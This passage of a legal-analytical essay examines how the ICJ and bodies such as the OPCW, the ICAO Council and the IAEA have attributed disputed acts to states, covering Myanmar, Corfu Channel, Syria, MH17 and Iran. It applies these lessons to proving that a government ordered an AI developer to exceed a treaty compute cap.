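### UN investigators in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

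The Gambia could not rely on earlier criminal judgments in its genocide case against Myanmar, so the parties argued at length about two UN bodies. The Human Rights Council had set up a fact-finding mission in 2017 to investigate abuses. The Council later created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for use in court. Myanmar refused to let the mission into the country, so the mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses elsewhere for its 2018 report.

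The Mission drew conclusions when it had reasonable grounds, a lower standard than the Court's. Myanmar therefore argued that "no reliance can be placed" on its findings, as the barrister Khan Khalid Adnan recounts in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*. Myanmar's lawyers said that a report does not deserve weight merely because the UN produced it, and that judges should consider its sources, methods and quality, and whether the investigators had access to the places and people concerned. They also accused the Mission of bias, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*, and objected to its use of anonymous witnesses, according to Just Security.

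The Gambia replied that Myanmar was trying to discredit the reports for gaps that Myanmar's own refusal to cooperate had caused. It also pointed to the authority the Court had given the Srebrenica report. Adnan thinks the judges should use a fact-finding report to identify patterns and leads, then reach their own conclusion from all the evidence.

Myanmar's objection is fair against the Mission's conclusions but weaker against the evidence behind them. A satellite image of a burned village is equally good evidence whatever standard of proof the investigator applied. But investigators who need only reasonable grounds might stop before they have tested a witness's account as a court would. Anonymous witnesses are a more serious difficulty, because the accused state cannot check whether they were where they claim to have been.

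In paragraphs 97 to 120 of the judgment, the ICJ discussed outside fact-finding in general, then assessed the Mission and the Mechanism (IIMM) separately. Paragraphs 121 to 127 cover other evidence. The judges relied on a UN body that is not a court, so they did not accept Myanmar's objection in its widest form. According to the IIMM's *ICJ* page, they gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were demanding. This is the Mechanism's own account of praise for its work, but the reason is notable because Myanmar had also asked the Court to look at method instead of UN status. The judges kept their own standard of proof for the case as a whole. A conclusion that the Mission had reached on reasonable grounds could not meet that standard alone, but the underlying testimony and images could help meet it.

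The Mechanism shared evidence as well as conclusions. It gave both parties 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports, records of meetings with two military defectors and a sworn statement by its head. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026), the Mechanism also mentions its expertise in analysing open sources and geographical data. The Court separately heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar.

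An AI inspectorate could prepare for a dispute in the same way. If it interviewed an engineer about who had approved a training run, it would need a full record of the questions and answers, and ideally the engineer's consent to testify. A report that said only that inspectors had reasonable grounds to suspect a ministry would give judges little to examine.

### The military's network of Facebook pages

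Part of the Myanmar case concerned a hidden state operation. In *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, Solomon (2026) describes the judges' findings on 43 Facebook pages that the military operated or was linked to. Investigators had counted more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech against the Rohingya on 36 of these pages between July and December 2017. Some pages were openly official, including the page of the commander-in-chief's office, which had about 2.9 million followers. Others looked like independent pages about news, celebrities or entertainment.

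The Gambia's claim drew on the Mechanism's analysis, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The Mechanism, which published the analysis in 2024, reported that the pages shared creators and administrators and had posted from internet addresses the military used. Identical material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes. Matthew Smith, a member of The Gambia's delegation, told TRT World that the evidence also included an affidavit from a senior executive at Meta, Facebook's owner.

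The finding is somewhat encouraging for an accuser who suspects that a government is hiding behind a private front, because it shows that technical records can connect seemingly unrelated pages. But if soldiers wrote the posts on a Facebook page, a state organ acted and Article 8 is not needed. A working AI company has managers and engineers who can decide to break a cap themselves, so a technical link to the government would not by itself prove that the government directed them.

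The comparison would be close if the developer were a shell company and army officers ran its data centre. For a real company, the most similar evidence would be system logs showing that someone at a ministry had approved each stage of the run or could stop it. If the developer rents its computing, an outside company may be able to supply such logs, as Meta could for Facebook. If the developer owns the data centre, investigators will probably have to get the logs from the developer or its government.

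Similar timing would also be weaker evidence in an AI case. Identical posts that appear on supposedly unrelated pages within minutes of each other are hard to explain without a common operator. But a developer that starts a large project shortly after a minister calls for faster progress may have been responding to the speech, without any direction from the state.

The judges used the Facebook campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent, together with discriminatory laws and other evidence. By fourteen votes to one, they rejected a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. Identifying who was behind the pages did not establish what those people intended. According to Solomon, the judges accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence but were not satisfied that their authors had the specific intent to destroy the group or had directly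 called for genocide.

### Collecting digital evidence and detecting forgeries

Public web pages can change or disappear, so an investigator who finds a revealing tender must be able to prove later what it contained. The most widely used guidance is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020. The protocol divides an investigation into six stages. It does not bind the ICJ, but following it makes evidence easier to defend.

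1. Online inquiry: the investigator searches for relevant material and records the searches, including those that might have cleared the accused.
2. Preliminary assessment: the investigator judges whether the tender is relevant, whether it looks reliable and how soon somebody might remove it.
3. Collection: the investigator captures the whole page, its web address, source code and attached files, and notes who captured it and when. Software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.
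4. Preservation: the investigator stores an untouched copy, works from duplicates and logs everyone who handles the original.
5. Verification: the investigator checks the source, the technical data in the file and the content. For the tender, this could mean comparing its reference number, official seal and delivery address with other records.
6. Analysis: the investigator works out what the verified material shows and what other explanations it allows.

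A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the investigator collected it. It cannot show whether a tender was already forged when it was posted online.

The ICJ faced forged documents long before generative AI. In a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, Bahrain challenged the authenticity of 82 documents Qatar had relied on, and in 1998 Qatar told the Court that it would disregard them all. Experts had been able to examine the papers, seals and handwriting, which a digital order from a ministry doesn't have. A forger can now produce such an order in good official prose, with a matching email chain and a recording of the minister. Satellite images can also be faked. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues at American universities used AI to generate convincing satellite images of a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, with features taken from Seattle and Beijing.

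Software that claims to detect AI-made material sometimes flags real items and misses fake ones, and forgers can test their work against it. Checking where an item came from is usually more reliable. An investigator can ask the satellite company for its original data, buy an image of the same site from a competitor, or look for a tender notice in a web archive that captured it before the dispute began. To pass these checks, a forger would have to deceive or break into several organisations that keep separate records. The checks work better for a building than for a leaked order, which may exist only in the copy the leaker supplied.

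Convincing forgeries also help a government that did give the order. Once people know that recordings are easy to fake, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a real one, an advantage that the lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend." The accuser must therefore be ready to prove that its evidence is genuine even if the other side offers no evidence of forgery. Inspectors with a right to copy files directly from the developer's and the ministry's systems could do this much more easily than journalists working from a leaked screenshot.

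## Inference from circumstances and from a state's refusal to answer

An accuser will rarely have a copy of the secret order, because any written record will be in the files of the government that denies giving it. Without a defector or an intercepted message, the accuser has to rely on circumstantial evidence, proving what it can, such as the timing of the training run and what officials did before and after it, and asking the judges to infer the order.

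### What the judges inferred in *Corfu Channel*

After mine explosions killed 44 British sailors and injured 42, Britain made several allegations against Albania, in case it could not prove the most serious one. In submissions reproduced in the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment, it alleged that the minefield was laid between 15 May and 22 October 1946 "by or with the connivance or knowledge of the Albanian Government". Failing that, Britain asked the judges to find that Albania knew the mines were there. Albania replied that Britain had proved none of these allegations.

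The Court first ruled out other causes. Albania had disputed in its written pleadings that the minefield was recent, but one of its lawyers conceded the point at the hearing. Albania also argued that somebody must have laid the mines after the explosions. The Court rejected this, partly because the damage to the ships matched the type of mine the Royal Navy found three weeks later.

The Court then held that Albania's control of its own coast did not prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But because a state's control of its territory often prevents a victim from obtaining direct proof of what happened there, the Court allowed Britain "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court gave such evidence special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion. The inferences must still "leave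 no room for reasonable doubt".

One group of facts concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania watched the channel closely, had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946, and insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After the explosions it protested about the British navy but not about the minelaying, although mining its waters without its consent would have gravely violated its sovereignty. It did not warn other ships or open a judicial investigation. The judges thought this made sense only if the government knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

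The other group concerned geography. The nearest mine lay about 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have worked in the area for at least two hours. A Swedish and a Dutch naval officer travelled to the Albanian port of Saranda for the Court, carried out tests, and reported that in normal weather, lookouts with binoculars at certain points on the coast must have noticed the operation. Albania's own statements showed that it had posted lookouts there. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for the explosions by eleven votes to five.

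The judges did not infer who had laid the mines. Albania had only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid them itself. Nobody had proved that Yugoslavia owned mines of this type, and the Court refused to conclude from its treaty of friendship with Albania that the two had committed a crime together. The evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying could not show who had done it. We would expect a watchful coastguard and a silent government if Albania had ordered the minelaying, but also if it had agreed to a neighbour's plan or merely ignored it.

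A government that licenses large data centres and monitors their power supply is in a position somewhat like Albania's. If a developer ran tens of thousands of chips for 90 days, an accuser could argue that the authorities must have noticed. This argument is weaker than the one against Albania, because a lookout who saw a ship laying mines would know what it was doing, but electricity readings don't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The argument would be much stronger if the developer had to report large training runs or the regulator could read its logs.

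The government's reaction would also be evidence. A government surprised by the news would probably question the company, suspend its licence and inform its treaty partners. Doing nothing would suggest that the government already knew, although it might only be protecting a valuable company. In either case, the accuser would still have to prove that the government ordered the company to act.

The reason for allowing more liberal inference is also weaker if the accuser can get the facts in other ways. The developer may have rented a data centre in a third country whose government is willing to hand over the logs, or the accused government may have let inspectors in. The accuser could not then easily complain that the accused state's control of its territory had made direct proof impossible.

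### The only reasonable inference

The Court developed a stricter-sounding test in its genocide cases, where the disputed fact is intent. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* it held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* it asked whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the acts. Before the Myanmar judgment, Adnan wrote that this test and the "fully conclusive" standard were "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

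Even the record of a secret meeting can fail the test. In the Croatian case, Serbia produced a transcript of a meeting on the island of Brioni on 31 July 1995, at which President Franjo Tudjman and his commanders planned an offensive against the Serb-held Krajina region. Tudjman spoke of striking such blows that the Serbs would practically disappear. The Court held that, at most, the leaders expected the offensive to make most Serbs flee and welcomed that result. Their words could reasonably mean something less than genocide. Similarly, if a minister were recorded telling a developer that the country "must not come second", the words could reasonably mean something less than an instruction.

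In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ discussed the test in paragraphs 438 to 443, then considered in the next 25 paragraphs whether anything other than genocidal intent explained Myanmar's conduct. The majority accepted Myanmar's claim that an armed group had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The majority inferred genocidal intent from facts that a campaign against an armed group does little to explain, including sexual violence, the targeting of children, and the razing of Rohingya villages combined with the organised settlement of other communities in the same areas.

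Forced displacement was harder to rule out. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* reports that a lawyer for The Gambia told the judges that roughly two-thirds of Myanmar's Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. An army that wanted to expel a population would cause such an exodus, and one that wanted to punish a whole community for an armed group's attacks might too. The six dissenting judges considered both explanations reasonable, but the majority listed forced displacement among the circumstances that supported an inference of genocidal intent.

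The majority could do this because people can have more than one aim. Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk! that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it can exist alongside other intents. An army may want to drive out some members of a group and destroy others. Proof that Myanmar wanted the Rohingya to leave would therefore defeat the claim only if that aim could reasonably explain the evidence without any intent to destroy them.

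Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on this distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Milanovic reports in his first post on the judgment for EJIL: Talk! that the dissenters would have reached the same conclusion even if everything the UN investigators had assembled were fully proven. He notes that the dissenters included the judges who had sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, and leaves open whether those cases would have ended differently under the majority's approach.

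Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, writing in Just Security, object that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this will strengthen the protection the Genocide Convention gives. Their concern is reasonable, because if a court can answer every rival explanation by saying that the accused may have had both aims, those explanations no longer limit what it may infer. The accuser should still have to point to evidence that the lesser aim does not explain.

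Klamberg proposes that courts test each alternative explanation by asking whether the evidence supports it and whether it excludes the alleged intent. This would not have ended the disagreement over Myanmar, because Milanovic is probably right that judges' underlying values influence how they read such evidence. But it would require judges to explain why they accept or reject each alternative, and it is easy to adapt to cases involving a company.

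### Innocent explanations for a developer's conduct

The test does not transfer exactly to an AI case. *'Where is my mind?'*, an article on how to identify a state's genocidal intent, points out that few international obligations require any intent. An accuser in an AI case would therefore have to prove that the state directed the company, but not why the government wanted the training run. Still, judges who treated the accusation as exceptionally grave would probably want the accuser to rule out every reasonable explanation that did not involve a state order, which is close to what *Corfu Channel* already requires.

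Both of Klamberg's questions can be put to the explanations a developer or its government is likely to offer.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Would it exclude a state order? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Sales forecasts from before the run and a commercial release soon after it | No, because a company can profit from work that a ministry ordered |
| Rivalry | A competitor's stronger model and internal messages about catching up | No, unless the messages show that the company decided before any official contacted it |
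| Miscounted computing | Engineers' estimates below the cap and a small excess | It would exclude an order to exceed the cap, but not an order to train the model |
| An over-eager local official | Messages from the city government and none from the capital | It would exclude an order from the ministry, but not one from the state |
| Anticipation of what the state wants | Public speeches, earlier rewards for similar projects and no contact about the run | Yes, if true |

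A developer would first say that it acted to make money or overtake its competitors, and this will usually be true. The accuser has to find something that these motives don't explain. It doesn't have to disprove the motives themselves, because they would also make a developer more willing to obey an order. If the developer cancelled profitable contracts to free up chips, then gave the finished model to a ministry without charge or publicity, a commercial motive would look much less likely.

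Blaming a city official may help a government less than it expects, because city governments are also part of the state. If the mayor used the powers of the office to tell the developer to exceed the cap, a court would probably treat that as the state's instruction, even if the national government had forbidden it. The result would be different if the mayor had acted as a private investor.

*'Where is my mind?'* tests the same rule with a hypothetical army unit that defies clear government orders by killing 5,000 members of a religious group, intending to destroy the group. On the ICJ's approach, the state has committed genocide, because the soldiers' intent counts as the state's. The article describes it as more intuitive to look for a state's intent in its central decision-making bodies. For an AI treaty, the choice between these approaches would matter only if the treaty reserved its heaviest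 penalties for deliberate breaches. The government could then argue that a mayor's defiance was not a national decision.

Anticipation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a company that guesses what its government wants behaves much like one that has received an order. A large project that starts soon after a leader's speech fits both explanations, and so does official silence afterwards. More facts of this kind do not help much, because anticipation explains them all. An emergency purchase of chips, cancelled holidays and a rushed launch are likewise weak evidence of state direction if a competitor's new model explains all of them.

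The accuser therefore needs a fact that would be surprising without an order. Suppose the state grid company reserved 100 megawatts for the developer three weeks before the developer applied for any power. Somebody in government must have known about the project early. That might not prove an instruction, since the founder could have asked a friendly official for help. The accuser would then have to establish who proposed the project. If the founder did, the official approved or assisted a private plan, but if the official told the founder to carry it out, the accuser has the instruction that Article 8 requires.

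A file that contains no order cannot count as proof that a state gave one and concealed it, because the file would look the same if nobody had given an order. Evidence that somebody destroyed records after the accusation can support that inference, provided that the accuser can show what those records were likely to cover.

### When a government refuses to produce evidence

Under Article 49 of its Statute, the ICJ can call on the parties to produce documents or give explanations, even before the hearing begins. If a party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal. It cannot search a ministry or fine the government, and the Statute does not specify what the judges should conclude from a refusal. They may draw an adverse inference, that the evidence would have harmed the party that withheld it, but they have been reluctant to do so.

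In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce naval orders that the Court had requested under Article 49. Albania complained that the British squadron had sailed through the channel in October 1946 to intimidate it, so the judges wanted to know what orders the ships had received. They asked for orders called XCU, which a British document had mentioned. Britain cited naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The judges said they could not know what the orders contained, but they would not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actual conduct showed. By fourteen votes to two, they found that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

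The Court treated Albania's silence after the explosions as evidence but drew nothing from Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders. This looks unequal, but it is partly justified because the judges could assess the passage without the orders, using evidence of how the British ships had behaved in the channel, including the position of their guns. If a government withheld its correspondence with a developer, judges would have no comparable substitute, because outsiders can't observe an instruction by watching a data centre.

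A closer precedent is *Bosnia v. Serbia*, where the missing documents might have shown what the leaders in Belgrade had decided. The Supreme Defence Council, which controlled the Yugoslav army, had kept minutes and transcripts of its wartime meetings. Serbia had given them to the Yugoslavia tribunal on condition that parts remain confidential, and Bosnia had only versions with those parts blacked out. Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain the full text, but the Court declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal. Bosnia also wanted the burden of proof on attribution reversed because Serbia refused to disclose the full text, but the Court did not reverse it. The judges wrote that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions, but they did not identify any conclusion they drew.

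Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, dissenting, thought the papers would probably have provided evidence on intent and attribution, the two questions on which Bosnia's main claim failed. His criticism is persuasive, because the Court required Bosnia to prove Serbia's role conclusively yet did not ask for the records most likely to reveal it. The full papers might not have changed the result, however. The Yugoslavia tribunal later relied heavily on the council's records when it tried Momčilo Perišić, a former Yugoslav army chief, and they revealed a good deal about the supplies and officers that Belgrade had sent to the Bosnian Serb army. But the ICJ had already accepted that Serbia gave such support, and Bosnia needed proof of an order or of control.

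Myanmar took part in the case The Gambia brought against it at the ICJ, but it had barred UN investigators from its territory. In its 2026 judgment, the court treated this non-co-operation as a matter of evidential weight (paragraphs 128 to 131) and dealt with the burden of proof separately (paragraph 79). The majority did not include non-co-operation among the factors from which it inferred genocidal intent (paragraphs 390 to 437), all of which concern what Myanmar and its forces did to the Rohingya. The Gambia had also gathered a great deal of evidence outside Myanmar, from survivors, defectors and satellites. A state alleging that another state directed an AI company might face the same lack of co-operation and have no witnesses abroad at all.

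The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization was more willing to consider drawing an adverse inference in a 1999 dispute between Brazil and Canada. Brazil alleged that a Canadian state agency had subsidised aircraft exports through cheap loans. A panel asked Canada for details of one financing deal. Canada refused, partly because of business confidentiality, and the panel drew no adverse inference. The Appellate Body let that decision stand but confirmed that panels may draw such inferences, and added that it might well have drawn one itself. The withheld information concerned a state's dealings with private business, as it probably would in an AI case, whereas the ICJ cases involved military secrets.

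### When silence can fairly count against a state

Suppose flight records and a leaked calendar show that a deputy minister met a developer's founder two days before a prohibited run began. The Court asks for the minutes. The government confirms that they exist but won't produce them, even in a closed session. An adverse inference would be fairly safe, because the judges know that the document exists, who holds it and why it is relevant, and they have independent evidence that supports the same conclusion. If the accuser had instead demanded every message between the government and the AI industry over five years, almost any government would refuse, and the refusal would reveal very little.

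A refusal is evidence of guilt only if a guilty government would be more likely to refuse than an innocent one, and many innocent governments would refuse too. The requested logs may come from a data centre that also runs models for the armed forces, and could show an enemy how much computing power the armed forces have. The requested minutes may identify an intelligence officer or record a legal discussion about a different project. Some governments resist on principle because they fear that one disclosure will lead to demands for others. Britain may have had such reasons in 1949, and the United States and China would both have them in an AI case.

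The strongest reason for caution about adverse inferences is that a government hiding a real military secret has to reveal it or risk a finding that it broke the treaty. Accusers could exploit this by making weak allegations to discover what a rival's data centres do. The developer's commercial secrets would also be at risk, especially if the accusing state had a competing developer of its own.

If secrecy were a complete excuse, however, any government could defeat the accusation by classifying the order. The Yugoslavia tribunal faced this problem in 1997, when Croatia refused to hand over military documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Its appeals judges ruled that a state could not withhold documents simply by invoking national security. They suggested that a state acting in good faith could let a single judge examine sensitive papers in private, without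 the other parties present, and could black out parts that were irrelevant to the trial. The tribunal could issue binding orders because the UN Security Council had used its enforcement powers to create it. The ICJ cannot compel a ministry to hand over its files, but it could consider whether the government was willing to accept a similar arrangement.

A government that offered to show the minutes to a neutral expert would do much to allay the suspicion, even if it refused to give its rival a copy. If it rejected every form of protected access, its claim that it was only guarding a secret would be much weaker. Unless a treaty attached consequences to a refusal, the judges would still have to decide how much to infer from it. They might reasonably conclude from the missing minutes that the deputy minister and the founder had discussed the training run. To conclude that the deputy minister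 had ordered it, they would need other evidence that the conversation went beyond a briefing, a request for help or a warning to stay within the cap.

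## How existing international bodies have blamed states for disputed acts

Most accusations that a state has broken a treaty never reach the ICJ. Some go to an organisation created by the treaty, or to investigators appointed by the UN Security Council. Several of these bodies have blamed governments that denied the accusations and kept investigators out. Their cases concern poison gas, a missile, uranium and smuggling, and most of the suspects were soldiers or officials rather than private companies.

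### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could decide whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. A joint OPCW-UN body named culprits until 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. No state has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. The staff team created to do this, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work a year later.

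The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team names the people, groups and governments involved in a chemical attack, but it is not a court. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team links conduct to a person or entity as a matter of fact and leaves legal conclusions to others. Member states decide whether a government has violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence.

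Its standard is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which it says requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. Meeting that standard can take a lot of work. The fifth report concerns a chlorine cylinder that fell near the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 people whom the team could name. Over 21 months, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had over 40,000 trajectories simulated to work out how the cylinder could have ended up where it was found. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder while operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit.

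The team also tested other explanations, including the claim that opponents of the government had staged the attack with an old cylinder and people pretending to be ill. The OPCW did not receive the cylinder until April 2017, more than six months after the attack, so someone could in theory have tampered with it. Laboratories therefore checked its corrosion, paint and brass valve for traces of chlorine. President Bashar al-Assad's government had argued that gassing an open valley would have been militarily futile, but the team found no concrete information to support the government's position.

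For each explanation, the team considered whether the chain of command had organised the operation or a "rogue" unit had acted alone. In its first report, in 2020, the team had no written order, but it had reasoned that attacks as strategic as those on the town of Ltamenah must have followed orders from senior commanders. This inference is easier to draw about an air force than about an AI developer, because pilots normally fly on orders, while companies start projects for their own reasons. Syria's legal responsibility also depended less on the inference, because a state is responsible for its air force even when a unit disobeys orders.

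The fourth report, in February 2024, blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the other four reports attributed to Assad's forces. The finding against one of Assad's enemies weakens the accusation that the team existed only to condemn him, though it does not prove that the team was impartial.

Syria and Russia called the team illegal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Russia argued that assigning blame was up to the Security Council and that the convention gave the OPCW no such power. The team's supporters replied that the convention requires the conference of member states to oversee its implementation and review compliance, which is difficult without asking who used the weapons. That reading is reasonable, though an explicit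 power in the convention would have avoided the dispute.

The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. A week earlier, the government had dismissed a finding about the town of Saraqib as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. It did not change its position after the vote. Syria cooperated only after Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities gave the team full access to the country and, in September 2025, documents about the Kafr Zeita attack. In May 2026 the OPCW reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria, although the old government had claimed to have declared everything, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

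### Flight MH17 and the aviation council

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, consists of 36 elected member states, whose diplomats spend most of their time on matters such as safety standards. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the Council also decides disputes about the treaty that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. The losing side may appeal to the ICJ.

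Australia and the Netherlands brought their complaint about the destruction of Flight MH17 in March 2022 under Article 3 *bis*, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. According to the Dutch foreign minister's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025), Russia withdrew from the case on 17 June 2024, the Council held its hearings on the merits without Russia, and on 12 May 2025 it decided by secret ballot that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis*. The vote was 22 to three, with ten abstentions.

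Australia sat on the Council but could not vote on its own dispute. A decision needs a majority of all 36 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The complaint succeeded with three more votes than it needed, and it was the first dispute the Council had decided on the merits. Later in May the Council unanimously ordered the parties to negotiate in good faith about the legal consequences. It adopted its full written decision on 30 June.

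Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Its main objection is that the Chicago Convention does not apply to what states do in an armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves their "freedom of action" in war. The Council read Article 89 together with Article 3 *bis* and held that lawful self-defence, and military operations that comply with the laws of war, do not violate Article 3 *bis*. On that reading, an attack on an airliner can still violate the article during a war.

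In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) offers another reply, arguing that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot use the war to escape its treaty obligations. But he concedes that this would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was already committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Russia also argues that the evidence did not meet the applicable standard and that the attack is not attributable to Russia, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). The Council's rules for disputes do not set a standard of proof, so the judges may have to decide what standard the Council, a body of diplomats, should apply. Russia suggests that separatists had captured the missile launcher from the Ukrainian army, according to JURIST's *Russia files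 appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*. The international investigation team concluded that the launcher came from a Russian army brigade, but it never publicly identified the crew who fired the missile.

If a Russian crew fired the missile, a state organ acted. If separatists fired it from a Russian launcher, the ICJ would have to consider whether Russia directed or controlled them, and under its judgment in *Nicaragua*, supplying the weapon would probably not be enough. The appeal could therefore produce a ruling on attribution that matters well beyond aviation, although the Court could also avoid the subject by deciding the case on Article 89.

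Russia's remaining complaint is bias. Its foreign ministry says the investigation relied on facts supplied mostly by Ukraine, an interested party, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. The Netherlands and Australia, which brought the complaint, also belonged to the investigation team. The concern about bias is a fair reason to examine the evidence closely, but Russia gave up its chance to challenge that evidence before the Council when it left the proceedings.

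Concern about asking diplomats to act as judges predates the MH17 case. In 2018 the ICAO Council rejected preliminary objections from Qatar's neighbours in their dispute with Qatar, by 23 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions, as the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records. The Council gave no explanation, according to the law journal note *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*. The ICJ upheld the decision in 2020 but said that reasons would help it with future appeals. Gevorgian (2020), the Court's Russian judge, warned in a declaration that each member state on the Council was likely to have "its own political agenda". In the MH17 case the Council did give written reasons, which the ICJ's judges can review.

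The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result in July 2025. The court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, though it gives the phrase its own meaning. It did not need to decide who had fired the missile, because it held Russia responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists, whose areas were under Russia's effective control. No government controls a private company in quite that way, so an accuser in an AI case would find it hard to avoid the question of who gave the order.

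The European judges also held that Russia had breached a separate duty to cooperate with the court, partly by failing to supply information. Under such a rule, a state that withholds evidence commits a violation even if the judges draw no adverse inference about the original charge.

As of December 2026 the appeal is pending. The Court gave Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its main written argument, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to answer. In *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ quotes the foreign ministry as saying that Russia has nine grounds of appeal and that the Council's decision is frozen. The ministry is right about the freeze, because the Chicago Convention suspends such decisions during an appeal. In September 2026 the five governments behind the investigation called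 for "full cooperation" in the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026).

### Undeclared nuclear material in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from judgment. Its inspectors visit sites, take samples and report to the director general, who reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board votes on whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report this to the UN Security Council under the agency's Statute.

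The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can act against a state without finding that anyone ordered a bomb. A standard safeguards agreement obliges the state to declare all nuclear material in its territory or under its control, whoever owns it. If inspectors find uranium at an undeclared site, they can hold the state to that obligation without establishing whether a ministry, a university or a company put it there. The Board may also act if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material to weapons. A government can meet that condition by keeping inspectors out, so secrecy helps it much less than it would before the International Court of Justice.

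The dispute behind the June 2025 resolution began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. The agency spent years asking where the particles had come from and judged Iran's answers not credible. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven members abstained.

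The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, which Iran called political. Iran argued that the Board had ended its review of Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, and suggested that sabotage might explain the particles. The resolution's supporters replied that inspectors had taken the samples after the 2015 decision and that the duty to declare nuclear material does not expire. Their reply is legally strong, and it relies on samples the agency collected itself rather than on the foreign intelligence whose authenticity Iran had disputed.

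Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost most of their access to the sites they most wanted to see. Iran now cites the episode as proof that cooperating with inspectors is dangerous, although the Board's finding did not authorise the attacks and Israel had probably planned its own long before. In November 2025 the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, again by 19 votes to 3.

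The Board has been more lenient with other countries. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and said that the government had not known. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. South Korea had volunteered the information, let inspectors in and stopped the work, so there were good reasons to treat it differently. But it was also an American ally, and Iranian officials have often pointed to the contrast.

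### The A. Q. Khan network

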